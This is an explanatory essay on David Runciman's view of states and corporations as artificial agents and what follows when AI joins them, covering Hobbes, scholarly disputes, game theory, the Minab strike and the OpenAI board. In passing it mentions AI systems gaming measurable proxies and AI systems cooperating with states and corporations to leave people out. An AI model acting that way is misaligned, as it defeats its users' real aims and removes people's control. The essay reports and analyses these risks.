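# David Runciman on states, corporations and AI as artificial agents

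## Runciman's work on technology and democracy before The Handover

David Runciman is a British political theorist who argues in *The Handover* (2023) that modern states and corporations were the first powerful artificial agents people built, centuries before computers. States and corporations already dominate the world that AI systems are entering, and Runciman thinks how the three interact will determine what sort of future people get.

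Runciman was professor of politics at Cambridge until 2024, when he left the post to work full-time on his podcast, and he is now an honorary professor there. He headed the university's Department of Politics and International Studies from October 2014 to October 2018. He also hosted Talking Politics, a weekly current affairs podcast, from 2016 to 2022, and has presented Past Present Future, a podcast on the history of ideas, since April 2023. In October 2026 he was partway through a series there on transhumanism, the movement to extend human capacities through technology. The University of Cambridge lists theories of the state and of political representation among his research interests, along with the role of technology in democratic politics. He wrote about the state first, turning his doctoral thesis into a book, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), and following it with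 the article "Is the State a Corporation?" (2000). He had therefore been asking what kind of thing a state is for nearly two decades before he related the question to AI.

His argument uses some vocabulary from AI research. In everyday speech, an agent is anything that acts, or more narrowly someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. AI researchers use the word for a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Something can act without understanding what it is doing, and Runciman's example is a thermostat turning on the heating. He uses "artificial agent" to mean something people have made that can act in the world with effects that can't be reduced to the acts of any one person.

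Alignment is the task of getting an agent to pursue what the people it serves want. It is difficult partly because designers often have to give a system a measurable proxy for the real aim, and a capable system may score very well on the proxy while missing the aim. Futurists use "the singularity" to mean a moment when machines improve so fast, perhaps by redesigning themselves, that human life changes beyond prediction. Runciman calls the transformation that modern states and corporations brought about the First Singularity, and the one that AI may bring the Second.

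### From networks to artificial agents

Runciman's work on technology in these years began with the internet. From 2014 to 2017 he directed a project on technology and democracy at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. In *New Times* (2016), a short New Statesman essay on the future of the left, he described how digital tools put the state under pressure from two sides. They had given individuals so much choice that government looked slow and unresponsive, and they had created global networks, some close to monopolies, that states had no idea how to control. Some activists hoped to use such networks to bypass elections. Runciman thought this wishful, because a network of like-minded people cannot change the preferences of people who disagree, and redistribution requires the power of the state. He wanted the left to "humanise the state" and use it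 to protect people from the relentless collection of information.

In that essay, Runciman contrasts machines with the state, though he doesn't separate them completely. He was willing to accept an "ugly, artificial politics", run by careerists, if it spared people an ugly, artificial world.

Meanwhile, a research project at Runciman's own university was applying similar worries directly to AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an institute based in Cambridge, ran a project on politics and democracy whose leader served from 2016 to March 2020. The researchers asked whether democratic institutions can handle a long transition to AI when governments think in electoral cycles and public opinion limits what they can do. The alternative might be a technocratic regime, in which experts write the rules, and the researchers wanted to know how much public confidence that would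 lose. They also asked whether machines can be politically accountable, which means answering for their decisions and bearing the consequences. Voters can remove a minister who decides badly. If they cannot do anything comparable to a machine, it becomes unclear who is accountable as machines do more of the work of government.

The project's description ends with the question of whether other forms of artificial agency, such as corporate decision-making, could "provide models for understanding AI". Lawyers and legislators have centuries of experience, some of it discouraging, in making companies answer for what they do. If the corporate model fits AI, that experience applies to AI too.

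In December 2017, Runciman compared states and corporations with AI in a talk at the machine-learning conference now known as NeurIPS, in Long Beach, California. The talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), was part of a symposium on kinds of intelligence, and its abstract mentions his interest in what "franchising out decisions to machines" does to democracy. He wrote about the visit in a diary for the London Review of Books of 25 January 2018.

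States were in the title of the talk, but the diary deals only with corporations. Other speakers had pointed out that adult humans are not the only model of natural intelligence, since children, animals and plants have their own kinds. Runciman made a similar point about artificial intelligence, with corporations as his example. He argued that a corporation takes in information and produces decisions that nobody can reduce to the input of individual people. This creates an old problem of blame, which he traced to the eighteenth-century jurist Edward Thurlow, who observed that a corporation has no body to punish and no soul to condemn, and so can do as it likes. Runciman's modern example was Uber. People who disliked the ride-hailing company tried to blame its co-founder, Travis Kalanick, for its conduct, but Kalanick left, poised to sell $1.4 billion of shares, and the business carried on.

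Runciman had described corporations in 2016 as the owners of a troublesome technology, but he now saw them as an early example of it. The claim was looser than it sounds, because he called corporations thinking machines and then admitted, "We don't really know whether they think at all." In his view, three hundred years of law on corporate responsibility had revealed little about what goes on inside them. The comparison rested instead on the difficulty of control. He judged corporations the biggest present threat to human survival, and predicted that if anyone did manufacture killer robots, it would be because the companies involved did not know how to stop it.

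### How Democracy Ends

Later in 2018, *How Democracy Ends* (Runciman, 2018) discussed the machines as part of a broader account of political decline. The book starts with the election of Donald Trump, which Runciman denied was the end of American democracy. He thought that "democracy could fail while remaining intact", with elections, legislatures, courts and a free press all continuing to function but no longer delivering what they should. People who watched for a return of the 1930s would, he thought, miss this more likely failure.

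He considered several ways democracy might end. The most familiar is a coup, which he thought improbable in societies as rich, elderly and networked as those of the West, although democracy can also be subverted without soldiers. Sean Kippin's review for the London School of Economics, *How Democracy Ends by David Runciman*, highlights the contrast between the Greek colonels' seizure of power in 1967 and the "silent coup" of the debt crisis, when international lenders pushed Greek budgets in a direction most Greeks opposed. Nuclear war or runaway climate change could also destroy democracy, along with much else. Even the prospect of catastrophe may do damage, because fear that once galvanised voters now tends to paralyse them. Voters might also replace democracy with something they think is better. John Gray (2018), in *How democracy dies*, suggests that Runciman saw only China as a credible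 rival.

The chapter "Technological takeover!" supplies most of what Runciman later reworked, and The Economist published a long extract from it with *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, an interview with him. He begins by arguing that a world of immensely powerful, unthinking machines is not a dystopia, because people have lived in one for a long time. The sociologist Max Weber called political parties machines and bureaucracy an iron cage, and could imagine no modern society without them. Gandhi saw the same machinery and hoped to escape it, but Runciman sides with Weber. He traces the picture back to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who described the state as an automaton, and reads Hobbes's robot as the machine that people created to master all the others for their benefit.

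This arrangement carried two risks. The state might be weaker than rival artificial creatures that were more ruthless and less human, or it might come to resemble the things it was supposed to regulate and, as he puts it, "go native".

Runciman sees corporations as the state's rivals. They have no conscience, some of them outlive everybody who works for them, and they create shell companies inside shell companies, which gives people a foretaste of self-replicating robots. Siemens and Allianz survived the destruction of Germany in the first half of the twentieth century and are still among the country's largest firms. The state was not always bound to win, either. The East India Company fought wars and raised taxes before Britain nationalised it in 1858. States asserted themselves only as they grew stronger and more democratic. Runciman's other example of this is Theodore Roosevelt's break-up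 of the American monopolies, which he credits less to Roosevelt than to the political machine behind him. Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple are a new kind of rival for the state, young companies that believe they are doing good and are not used to being loathed.

In The Nation's *Is This Really How it Ends?* (2019), the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller concedes that comparing Facebook with the state looks implausible at first. Facebook's power is to connect people, whereas the state, like Hobbes's sovereign with his sword, can coerce them. But the company hoards authority much as a sovereign does, with a steep hierarchy above its flat network of users and no accountability to democratic institutions. Runciman told The Economist that if Facebook's two billion members came into conflict with its owner, Mark Zuckerberg, he would probably win because he sets the rules.

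In *How Democracy Ends*, Runciman wrote that emperors have hidden weaknesses and that a pharaoh is no match for the machine-like efficiency of a modern state. He did not think Zuckerberg was dangerous in the way an emperor is. He wrote that "the real threat comes if Facebook is able to mimic the Leviathan", presumably by becoming as impersonal and as hard to do without as the state itself. Müller also points to a conflict over knowledge. Democracy keeps the future open and lets people change their minds, while the internet companies make money by giving people more of what they already like.

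Runciman expected people to leave decisions to machines without much drama. Intelligent robots were "still some way off", he wrote in the preface, but semi-intelligent ones were already taking the decisions that people were too busy to make, under the control of corporations less accountable than any in modern political history. He did not want people to take back all of those decisions. In an interview about the book with Andy Fitch, he accepted that machines might have to take over some functions of the democratic state. Politicians would then need new skills of storytelling and empathy to connect technical solutions with the lives of the people affected. Fitch pointed out that somebody must still decide which problems most need solving, or technology will steer people towards the problems that machines are good at. Runciman agreed that this called for human capacities, and admitted that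 a politician would have to be brave to offer voters "a partial democratic package".

This comes close to answering the Leverhulme project's question about technocracy. Machines can do some of the state's work, but government by experts is a dead end for people who have already known democracy. He told Fitch that experts prepare for the problems they foresee, while a democracy treats no question as settled.

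In *Tyranny by Facebook or by Leviathan?*, written for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, Pierre Lemieux argued that Runciman had misidentified the danger. He disputed the book's remark that Zuckerberg was "a bigger threat to American democracy than Donald Trump". Lemieux argued that surveillance becomes dangerous when somebody can use it to coerce, and that advertising is far less coercive than the state's prisons. A user can disconnect from Facebook much more easily than a citizen can "close one's account with the state". Private interests sometimes capture governments, but in his view the harm still comes through the state's power.

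Lemieux's objection is serious, especially because Runciman had himself acknowledged that digital technology had done more to strengthen the Leviathan than to free individuals from it. His example was China, where the state combined algorithms with mass surveillance. Runciman has to reply that voters can hold a democratic state to account but not Facebook, and that they have no other instrument large enough to restrain such a company. That reply is fair as long as the state stays on its citizens' side. If the state stops doing so, as he had warned it might, Lemieux has the stronger argument.

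### The state among the machines

By the start of 2020 Runciman was describing states in the terms he had used for corporations in Long Beach. On 22 January that year the technology writer Azeem Azhar released *Superintelligence Already Rules the World* (Azhar, 2020), a 39-minute podcast conversation with him. Runciman argued that artificial decision-making machines, called corporations and states, have existed for hundreds of years and have hugely accelerated the development of societies. He later expanded the idea of this acceleration into the First Singularity. He and Azhar also discussed how the contest between private companies and states would shape technology, and why AI developers should take account of politics.

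Runciman had already called the state a machine in 2018, before *The Handover*. At that time he presented it as the threatened party, a machine that people had made for their own protection and could still use against Facebook. *The Handover* (2023) groups the state with corporations and AI systems, and Runciman regards all of them with the same mixture of gratitude and alarm. He writes that states and corporations have helped to conquer poverty and disease but have also produced global wars and colonial exploitation, and that they will be responsible if the world ends in a nuclear exchange or an uninhabitable climate. He also considers the possibility that states, corporations and AI systems might start to cooperate with one another and leave human beings out.

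In 2018 Runciman thought intelligent robots were some way off, but he was later writing about GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that scored in the top tenth on law school bar examinations. This progress made the earlier remedy harder to rely on, since people might need protection from a state that had such systems. Runciman still does not think people can do without artificial agents. He thinks they will have to work out which of these agents gives them the best chance of remaining human, and side with it.

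## How a state or a corporation can be an artificial agent

A state can be an artificial agent only if a group of people can act as one thing, distinct from its members. Runciman starts the first chapter of *The Handover* with a management training exercise that shows how this might happen. A team has to cross a conference room carpet that represents a river full of sharks or poison, with pieces of paper for islands. The gaps are too wide for anyone to cross alone, so the trainees have to build staging posts and ferry one another over. They also need a plan, which may come from someone taking charge or from an argument and a vote.

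The trainees have to form a collective body, which pools their strength, and a collective mind, which decides how to use it. Runciman points out that many groups form only one of these. The migrant labourers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar supplied the strength but had almost no say in the project. The architects could make decisions together without putting their bodies at risk. Machines vary in the same way. An algorithm can solve problems without a body, while the monster in the Frankenstein films has enormous strength and little understanding. Asking whether the state is like a machine therefore involves two questions, whether it thinks and whether it acts.

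### Robot, algorithm or AI

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, during the upheaval of the English Civil War and just after the Thirty Years War. He wanted a power strong enough to stop people killing one another. On the first page he writes that human beings can imitate God's art and make an "Artificial Animal". He asks why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, should not count as artificial life, when the heart is only a spring and the joints are wheels. He says people use the same art to make the state, an "Artificiall Man" bigger and stronger than the natural man it is meant to protect. Runciman told the journalist Helen Lewis, in a conversation published as *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), that he had read the book many times before this opening struck him.

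Runciman tries three modern names for Hobbes's state. "Robot" is closest to Hobbes's own word, automaton, but people can see and touch a robot, as they can a watch. They can't see or touch the state, which the frontispiece of *Leviathan* depicts as a giant made of little people. Runciman was less careful in conversation with Lewis, when he called the state "just a bloody robot".

"Algorithm" is a better name, because an algorithm is a way of organising information to produce an outcome and is no more tangible than a recipe. Runciman never fully withdraws the name, and he writes that the state is an algorithm for producing safer, healthier and happier human beings. But an algorithm, like a recipe, needs someone to carry it out, whereas a state already includes the soldiers and clerks who carry out its decisions.

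The third candidate is AI. George Dyson, a historian of science, argued in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) that Leviathan was a diffuse artificial organism that combined the thinking of many people, much as a neural network combines many simple units. Runciman likes the idea but doesn't think it fits Hobbes's account. Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own, and he thought groups were usually stupider than the people in them. He knew a monarch might be an idiot, but he still preferred monarchy because he thought that was better than endless violent disagreement about who should rule.

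Later in the book, Runciman compares the state to a set of dice, in a passage that Gideon Lewis-Kraus quotes in his New Yorker review, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*. Dice settle a question whether or not they settle it well. The state consists of people, so its answers may improve as people get better at finding them, but it can do its basic job without being clever.

Runciman concludes that the state is an artificial agent whose power lies in what it can make happen. Its decisions may be as foolish as anybody's, but they have effects on a scale no individual could match. He gave Lewis the example of a president pressing the nuclear button, which has an effect only because other people have already built an elaborate military and bureaucratic structure behind it. Corporations give people in business the same kind of reach. Jeff Bezos took up the old idea of selling books by post,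 and Runciman thinks his genius lay in building a company that could do it on a vast scale.

### The mask and the dispute with Skinner

Hobbes had a more exact term, the artificial person, for an entity to which we attribute the words and actions of the people who speak and act for it. "Person" comes from the Latin *persona*, which originally meant a mask. When an actor plays Agamemnon, the audience takes the actor's words as Agamemnon's. Similarly, when a president signs a treaty, people treat the signature as the state's, and later governments have to honour it. Fleming points out in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash* that if the obligation belonged to the government that signed the treaty, the treaty would lapse with every change of government.

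In Runciman's version, the wearer and the mask together make a powerful creature that "cannot be reduced to either component". The state cannot sign anything without an official, and the official's signature would bind nobody else without the state. Runciman was already using the image in his 1997 book, in a chapter called *The mask of the state*. The chapter discusses the English political theorist Ernest Barker, who described the state as a stage with persons acting on it. Runciman objected that a stage was too passive an image to convey agency.

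Runciman's dispute with the historian Quentin Skinner also centred on who acts when the state acts. Hobbes makes the state the holder of sovereign power, yet he also calls it "but a word, without substance", and Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, asked how a word could make laws and declare war. He answered that one party's action can count as another's if somebody with the right to authorise it has done so. A bridge cannot appoint anyone, but its owner can appoint an overseer, whose actions on the bridge's behalf then count as the bridge's own. Skinner called things like the bridge purely artificial persons and placed the state among them. He thought that the overseer's actions truly belonged to the bridge, whereas the actions of an actor playing Agamemnon belonged to Agamemnon only by fiction.

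Runciman disagreed in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000), arguing that the state was a person by fiction. *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash* explains that this puts the state among Hobbes's "incapable agents", such as young children and bridges, which can neither act for themselves nor choose who acts for them. Skinner later accepted Runciman's term.

Other scholars accept neither version. Simendić (2018) observes in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth* that Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man but never to an artificial person, and Johan Olsthoorn argues in *Leviathan Inc* that the fiction reading misconstrues Hobbes's theory. One difficulty is that Hobbes says nobody can represent a bridge or a hospital until there is a civil government. The first state could hardly have come into being in the same way, since no state existed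 before it.

*The Handover* looks inconsistent with Runciman's reply of 2000. In the reply he likened the state to an incapable agent, but in the book he writes that it has an "ability to act in its own right" and that this is why Hobbes called it an artificial person. Fleming builds on Runciman's earlier reading and reaches the opposite conclusion to the book's. He calls Hobbes's state a character and the sovereign the actor who plays it, so the state has no more agency than a bridge. He quotes Hobbes's statement that the commonwealth has no "capacity to doe any thing, but by the Representative". In a later exchange, *Reply to Critics by Sean Fleming (5)*, he adds that the state has no will that could differ from the sovereign's.

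Runciman can be defended up to a point. *Poznámka 51*, a footnote on the website of the Czech philosophy journal Reflexe, quotes him, apparently from the reply to Skinner, as saying that the state, although a fictional person, is "also a person in the real world". He has not since dropped the idea that the state is a fiction. *Leviathan 2.0*, Bryan Appleyard's 2023 review in Engelsberg Ideas, quotes him describing the state as something "in which we believe" because of its machine-like organisation. If the agent is the mask together with everyone who wears it, the combination can act even though the mask alone cannot. This seems to be what Runciman means, and it makes the two works compatible. If Fleming is right, it probably isn't what Hobbes meant, so Hobbes supports the comparison with a machine better than the claim about agency.

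### A decision that most members oppose

Fleming writes in *The two faces of personhood* that if Hobbes's theory contains any primitive corporate agents, they are representative assemblies. A king can make up his own mind, but an assembly has to combine its members' opinions, and this can produce a result that most of them oppose.

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma and has worked on it with Christian List. He uses it in *Groups with Minds of their Own* to argue that some organisations are group agents, with aims and judgements of their own. Suppose three company directors have to decide whether to recall a heater. They all agree that the company should recall it if it has a fault and that kind of fault is dangerous, but not otherwise.

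| | Does the heater have the fault? | Is that kind of fault dangerous? | Should the company recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. This can happen because any two majorities in a group of three need to share only one member. Here, two of the three directors accept each premise, but only director A accepts both.

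The board can vote directly on the recall and reject it, but then it can't give a reason that a majority of its members believes. Or it can vote on the two premises and accept the conclusion that follows, which means recalling the heater although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Pettit argues that organisations under pressure to be consistent have to let their earlier judgements govern later ones in something like this way. Their judgements can then differ sharply from those of their members, and he insists that this requires no collective consciousness.

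Anyone who knew the rule and how the directors would vote on the premises could predict the result. But the directors' opinions about the recall do not explain it, and a different rule would have produced a different decision from the same three people. This is a precise sense in which a group's decision may not be reducible to what its members want. The dilemma is less useful to Runciman on agency, because it concerns judgement and he locates the state's power in action. He is also wary of the idea of group minds, because people who claim to know what a group thinks have often used that claim to silence individuals.

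Runciman's own example of a decision that came out of an organisation's structure is OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He told Lewis that three of the six board members were worried about the dangers of AI and needed to win over only one more. He compared the dismissal to Altman being fired by ChatGPT, and said that the internal structure of such companies matters as much as the algorithms or the clever people. However, Altman was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, so the board's rules explain only his dismissal.

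### Replication and the First Singularity

If organised groups can be artificial agents, some very powerful ones existed long before Hobbes. The Catholic Church is a corporate body that has lasted two thousand years, and Rome lasted longer than any state that exists today has. Runciman nevertheless denies that ancient Rome was a robot. He thinks modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with their ancient predecessors, and he sees replicability as the most important difference. Pre-modern forms of collective life were very hard to transplant, whereas the modern forms can work with different people in very different circumstances. Runciman argues that Denmark and South Korea must have something in common, since both are prosperous and they share so little else.

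He dates the modern state from the seventeenth century and the modern corporation from the eighteenth and nineteenth. Their spread helped cause the First Singularity, in which economic growth took off after millennia of near-stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. Outside estimates support his account of the size of the change. The Maddison Project, a database of historical national accounts, puts average world income per head, adjusted for prices, at roughly $1,100 in 1820 and $15,000 in 2018. Income rose nearly fourteenfold, or about 1.3 per cent a year. Historical estimates put life expectancy at birth at around 30 years in 1800, and the United Nations estimated it at 73 in 2024.

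It is harder to say how much of this states and corporations caused. Runciman lists other names that people give the transformation, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck, and claims only that modern states and corporations "facilitated" it. The dates fit this modest claim, since modern states existed for well over a century before incomes took off and so cannot have been enough by themselves. Most of the gain in life expectancy came after 1900, with clean water, vaccines and antibiotics. Governments and companies delivered these to huge numbers of people, which illustrates the reach Runciman has in mind, but these advances also depended on scientific knowledge.

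He made a stronger claim to Lewis, that powerful states combined with powerful corporations usually trigger extraordinary growth. He explains this growth as the result of a balance between the two. Lewis-Kraus reports that he borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, with a state that becomes exploitative and corrupt on one side and corporations that make their own rules on the other. If the corridor is narrow, countries that copy these institutions will often fail to achieve the same prosperity.

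### Eagleton's objections

Oliver Eagleton, an editor at the New Left Review, attacked both Runciman's concept and his history in *David Runciman's armchair politics* (2023). He complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it to mean only "collective". Merion West's review of *The Handover* makes the same complaint about "robot" and "state".

Runciman has part of an answer. He describes automata as "made not born", and his account of the mask explains how people can make an agent by speaking in its name. He does distinguish the artificial from the collective, writing in a passage Eagleton himself quotes that crowds "form and disperse naturally, much like groups of animals". A crowd is collective but not artificial, because nobody has given it a procedure for deciding or an office from which to speak.

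The step from "artificial" to "inhuman" is weaker. People also make choirs and village councils, and it would be odd to call those inhuman just because somebody set them up. Eagleton thinks the step makes any attempt to bring the state closer to the people look doomed.

He also questions the history, asking whether feudalism did not spread across large parts of the globe too. It did, but that is consistent with Runciman's claim that pre-modern institutions were hard to transplant. Runciman could add that feudal ties bound a particular lord to a particular vassal, while a modern office continues when its holder changes.

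Eagleton's other historical example is harder for Runciman to answer. Eagleton doubts that the present British and Bolivian states are just copies of one design, and says that colonialism, conflict and revolution made them what they are. Runciman's comparison of Denmark with South Korea cannot settle this. Steve Donoghue calls the passage "startlingly stupid" in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, which is unkind, but the comparison does look only at successes. To show that a common blueprint made both countries rich, Runciman would also have to consider countries that adopted similar institutions and stayed poor. He concedes that transplanting institutions is harder than it looks. Local history then has to explain much of the difference between success and failure, as Eagleton says.

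Eagleton's most serious charge is about force. Runciman writes that "we" built states and corporations for our own convenience and handed control to them. Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. In his view, the liberal state was never as independent as Runciman suggests. It worked for a particular class by opening markets and securing cheap labour through coercion, and he calls the result "a smash-and-grab".

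Runciman acknowledges this violence. He names colonial exploitation in his introduction, and he told Lewis that the modern state had created the worst wars in history and was capable of genocide. A state that served one class could also still be an artificial agent, just as a lawyer who works for one client is still an agent. But Runciman presents colonial exploitation as an example of what happens when the machines go wrong, whereas Eagleton says violence was one of the ways they spread. Runciman gives no good answer to that in his introduction or first chapter. He describes the state as a robot whose human parts "join in willingly", but many people had no such choice.

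Besides the state that people set up by agreement, Hobbes described sovereignty "by acquisition", in which they submit to a conqueror. Skinner points out that Hobbes never mentions the person of the state when discussing this second kind, and doubts that he had fully worked out how the two ideas fitted together. Runciman bases his willing robot on the first kind, but he would need the second to explain how the modern state spread to much of the world.

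## What Runciman expects when AI joins states and corporations

Runciman's forecast starts from the fact that AI is entering a world dominated by states and corporations. He thinks a Second Singularity is possible, perhaps soon, in which thinking machines would lift more of the limits on what people can do. In *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman’s The Handover*, Donohoe, then Ireland's minister for public expenditure, explains that the change could extend to human biology if robotics and synthetic biology lengthen lives and add to people's abilities.

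Runciman is less impressed by what computers have done so far, and asks whether the iPhone has added as much to human well-being as "the humble washing machine". In October 2026, on Past Present Future, he and his guest Duncan Bell discussed whether supercomputers had pointed to new possibilities for people or to their obsolescence. Neither the programme notes nor the book gives an answer.

### Competition or cooperation

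Runciman expects states and corporations to fight over AI, and he thinks China, the United States, the European Union and India are already going about it differently. He also fears that states and corporations might stop fighting and start to cooperate with each other and with AI systems, without considering people. Until now states and corporations have needed people to function, which has given people some hold over them, but thinking machines may remove that need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger at length.

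Runciman would bet on the state in a contest with a company. He told Helen Lewis that even the most powerful companies have neither an army nor a currency, and that when Mark Zuckerberg planned a currency, Libra, the US Treasury "killed it like that". The New York Times' *The AI laden future we feared is already here* describes a later, more direct confrontation, in which the Trump administration threatened to destroy one of America's leading AI companies. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called this an announcement of "corporate murder", although he expected the company to survive.

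The European Union relies on legislation, the AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine the companies. Enforcing published rules is very different from telling companies, in Ball's paraphrase, to do business on the government's terms. Runciman's forecast covers both, but only enforcing published rules obviously gives the public more control over AI.

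There is also evidence of cooperation. Runciman told Lewis that Silicon Valley makes much of its money from services that capture government agencies, and that the investor Peter Thiel had understood that "the best monopoly is the state's monopoly". Thiel co-founded Palantir, whose software now helps the Pentagon choose targets. Dunn (2026) reported in *The silent coup* that text written by a large language model had ended up in a British act of parliament, and that the officials who knew had decided not to disclose this. Parliament passed the act, so its members remain answerable for every line, but voters can't object to a practice they don't know about.

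### Four ways to lose control

Researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, worry mostly about AI, climate change, engineered or escaped diseases, and nuclear war. Runciman told Lewis that all four are in the hands of states and corporations. If killer robots do attack people, he said, it will be because people lost control of "the political and economic machines that organize our world", not of the robots. He thinks people badly neglect the nuclear danger, partly because they imagine a mad leader giving the order and overlook the bureaucracy that would carry it out.

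The claim fits nuclear war best, since only states have the weapons, and biological terror less well, because a small group might release a pathogen without the backing of a state or company. With AI, Runciman sets up an unnecessary choice, because a company could be doing what its owners and regulators wanted and still lose control of a system it built.

Runciman said that about 100 corporations are directly or indirectly responsible for 70 per cent of carbon emissions, though he added that he wasn't sure how accurate this was. The figure appears to come from the 2017 *Carbon Majors Report* by CDP, a charity that collects environmental data from companies. CDP linked 100 fossil fuel producers to 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988. Industrial emissions exclude those from sources such as deforestation, and roughly nine-tenths of the producers' share came from customers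 burning the fuel. The producers include state-owned companies such as Saudi Aramco, and CDP counted China's coal industry as a single producer.

Runciman remembered the number nearly right, and the presence of so many state producers fits his argument. But he used the number to argue that rewiring 100 corporations is easier than changing people's habits. If most of the emissions come from customers, rewiring the producers means changing what millions of people drive and how they heat their homes.

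### War as a game of chicken

In a game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Runciman applied this to nuclear deterrence and to a possible conflict over Taiwan. Each side wants the other to believe that it will not back down, but a human being who has to launch the weapons might. A robot "won't have qualms", so a state can make its threat more credible by showing that fewer people are involved in the decision.

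The payoffs below are illustrative, with State A's given first.

| | State B backs down | State B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| State A backs down | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| State A holds firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A thinks B will hold firm with probability *p*. Holding firm is then worth 1 − 11*p* to A on average, and backing down is worth −*p*, so A does better by holding firm only if *p* is below one in ten. If B hands the decision to a machine that always holds firm, and A can see this, *p* becomes 1 and A should back down, so B wins by giving up its freedom to choose. B doesn't have to automate completely, because anything that pushes *p* above one in ten has the same effect on A.

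A can reason the same way. If both states install such machines before either can respond to the other, nobody is left who can swerve, and each state loses 10.

Automation can also go wrong when only one side automates. If B's machine might start a war by mistake after A has backed down, B's gamble is worse than mutual restraint once the chance of a mistake exceeds one in eleven. If the loss from war is 1,000 instead of 10, which is closer to the nuclear case, the limit falls to about one in a thousand.

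The logic is sound, but Runciman also said that China was investing in AI weapons "precisely because" of it. He gave Lewis no evidence for that motive, and speed is a simpler reason for armed forces to invest in AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools helped American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek).

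### The Minab school strike

Cooper spoke less than two weeks into the American and Israeli war on Iran. On the war's first day, 28 February 2026, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Other death tolls differ slightly.

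Palantir's Maven Smart System helped attack more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Brian Hudson writes in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

The school in Minab stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Unni Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) draws on a Bloomberg investigation to explain what went wrong. Years earlier, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground, and some intelligence analysts had noticed them. But the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and Maven recommended it as a target. Bloomberg's sources also said that some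 staff at Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The military's civilian-harm team, which had lost staff, did not assess the site.

Who made the decision is still in dispute. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered the attack. In July, President Trump dismissed the evidence of American responsibility by calling it "AI" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*). The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November, so much of the account of how the school became a target depends on anonymous officials.

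If that account is right, in the Minab case a human error stayed in the database and the software passed it on faster than people were likely to catch it. This complicates Runciman's remark to Lewis that states and corporations like AI because it removes human error. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had largely performed as programmed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does.

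The strike also doesn't match the game of chicken, in which a state removes people from the decision so that nobody can hesitate. A person probably approved the attack at Minab. Qualms could have helped only if that person had known the building was a school, and the analysts who had noticed the playground worked in a different part of the organisation. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of an American warship, with little or no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Runciman's emphasis on the organisation around the weapon fits the strike better than his contrast between people and robots does.

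### The OpenAI board

Runciman attributed Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 to the structure of its board, which had no duty to maximise profit. Altman returned five days later, after Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the authority under the rules to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft supplied most of its money and computing power. Runciman's explanation covers Altman's return only if "structure" also includes who depends on whom, but it is then hard to see what the term would exclude.

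Runciman also told Lewis that technology companies tend to begin with rule-breaking founders and end up with conventional managers, because they learn that following rules makes them stronger. He cited Apple, where Tim Cook succeeded Steve Jobs. The reverse happened at OpenAI, at least in 2023, when a founder defeated the board that was supposed to restrain him.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation and removed an earlier limit on investors' returns. The directors of such a corporation have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit behind the company, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove directors. It held a stake of about 26 per cent, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. Investors had pushed hard for new terms, which suggests they shared Runciman's view of how much structure matters. A future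 board could still dismiss a chief executive, but the new rules do not stop employees from walking out again.

### Redesigning the institutions

Runciman nevertheless thinks better design is the answer. When a teacher asked him whether AI was good or bad, he said it was always both, depending on how people design the institutions that control it. He applies this to the older machines too. He said that to prevent nuclear war, Americans should avoid electing Trump, but also change the infrastructure that turns a president's order into an attack.

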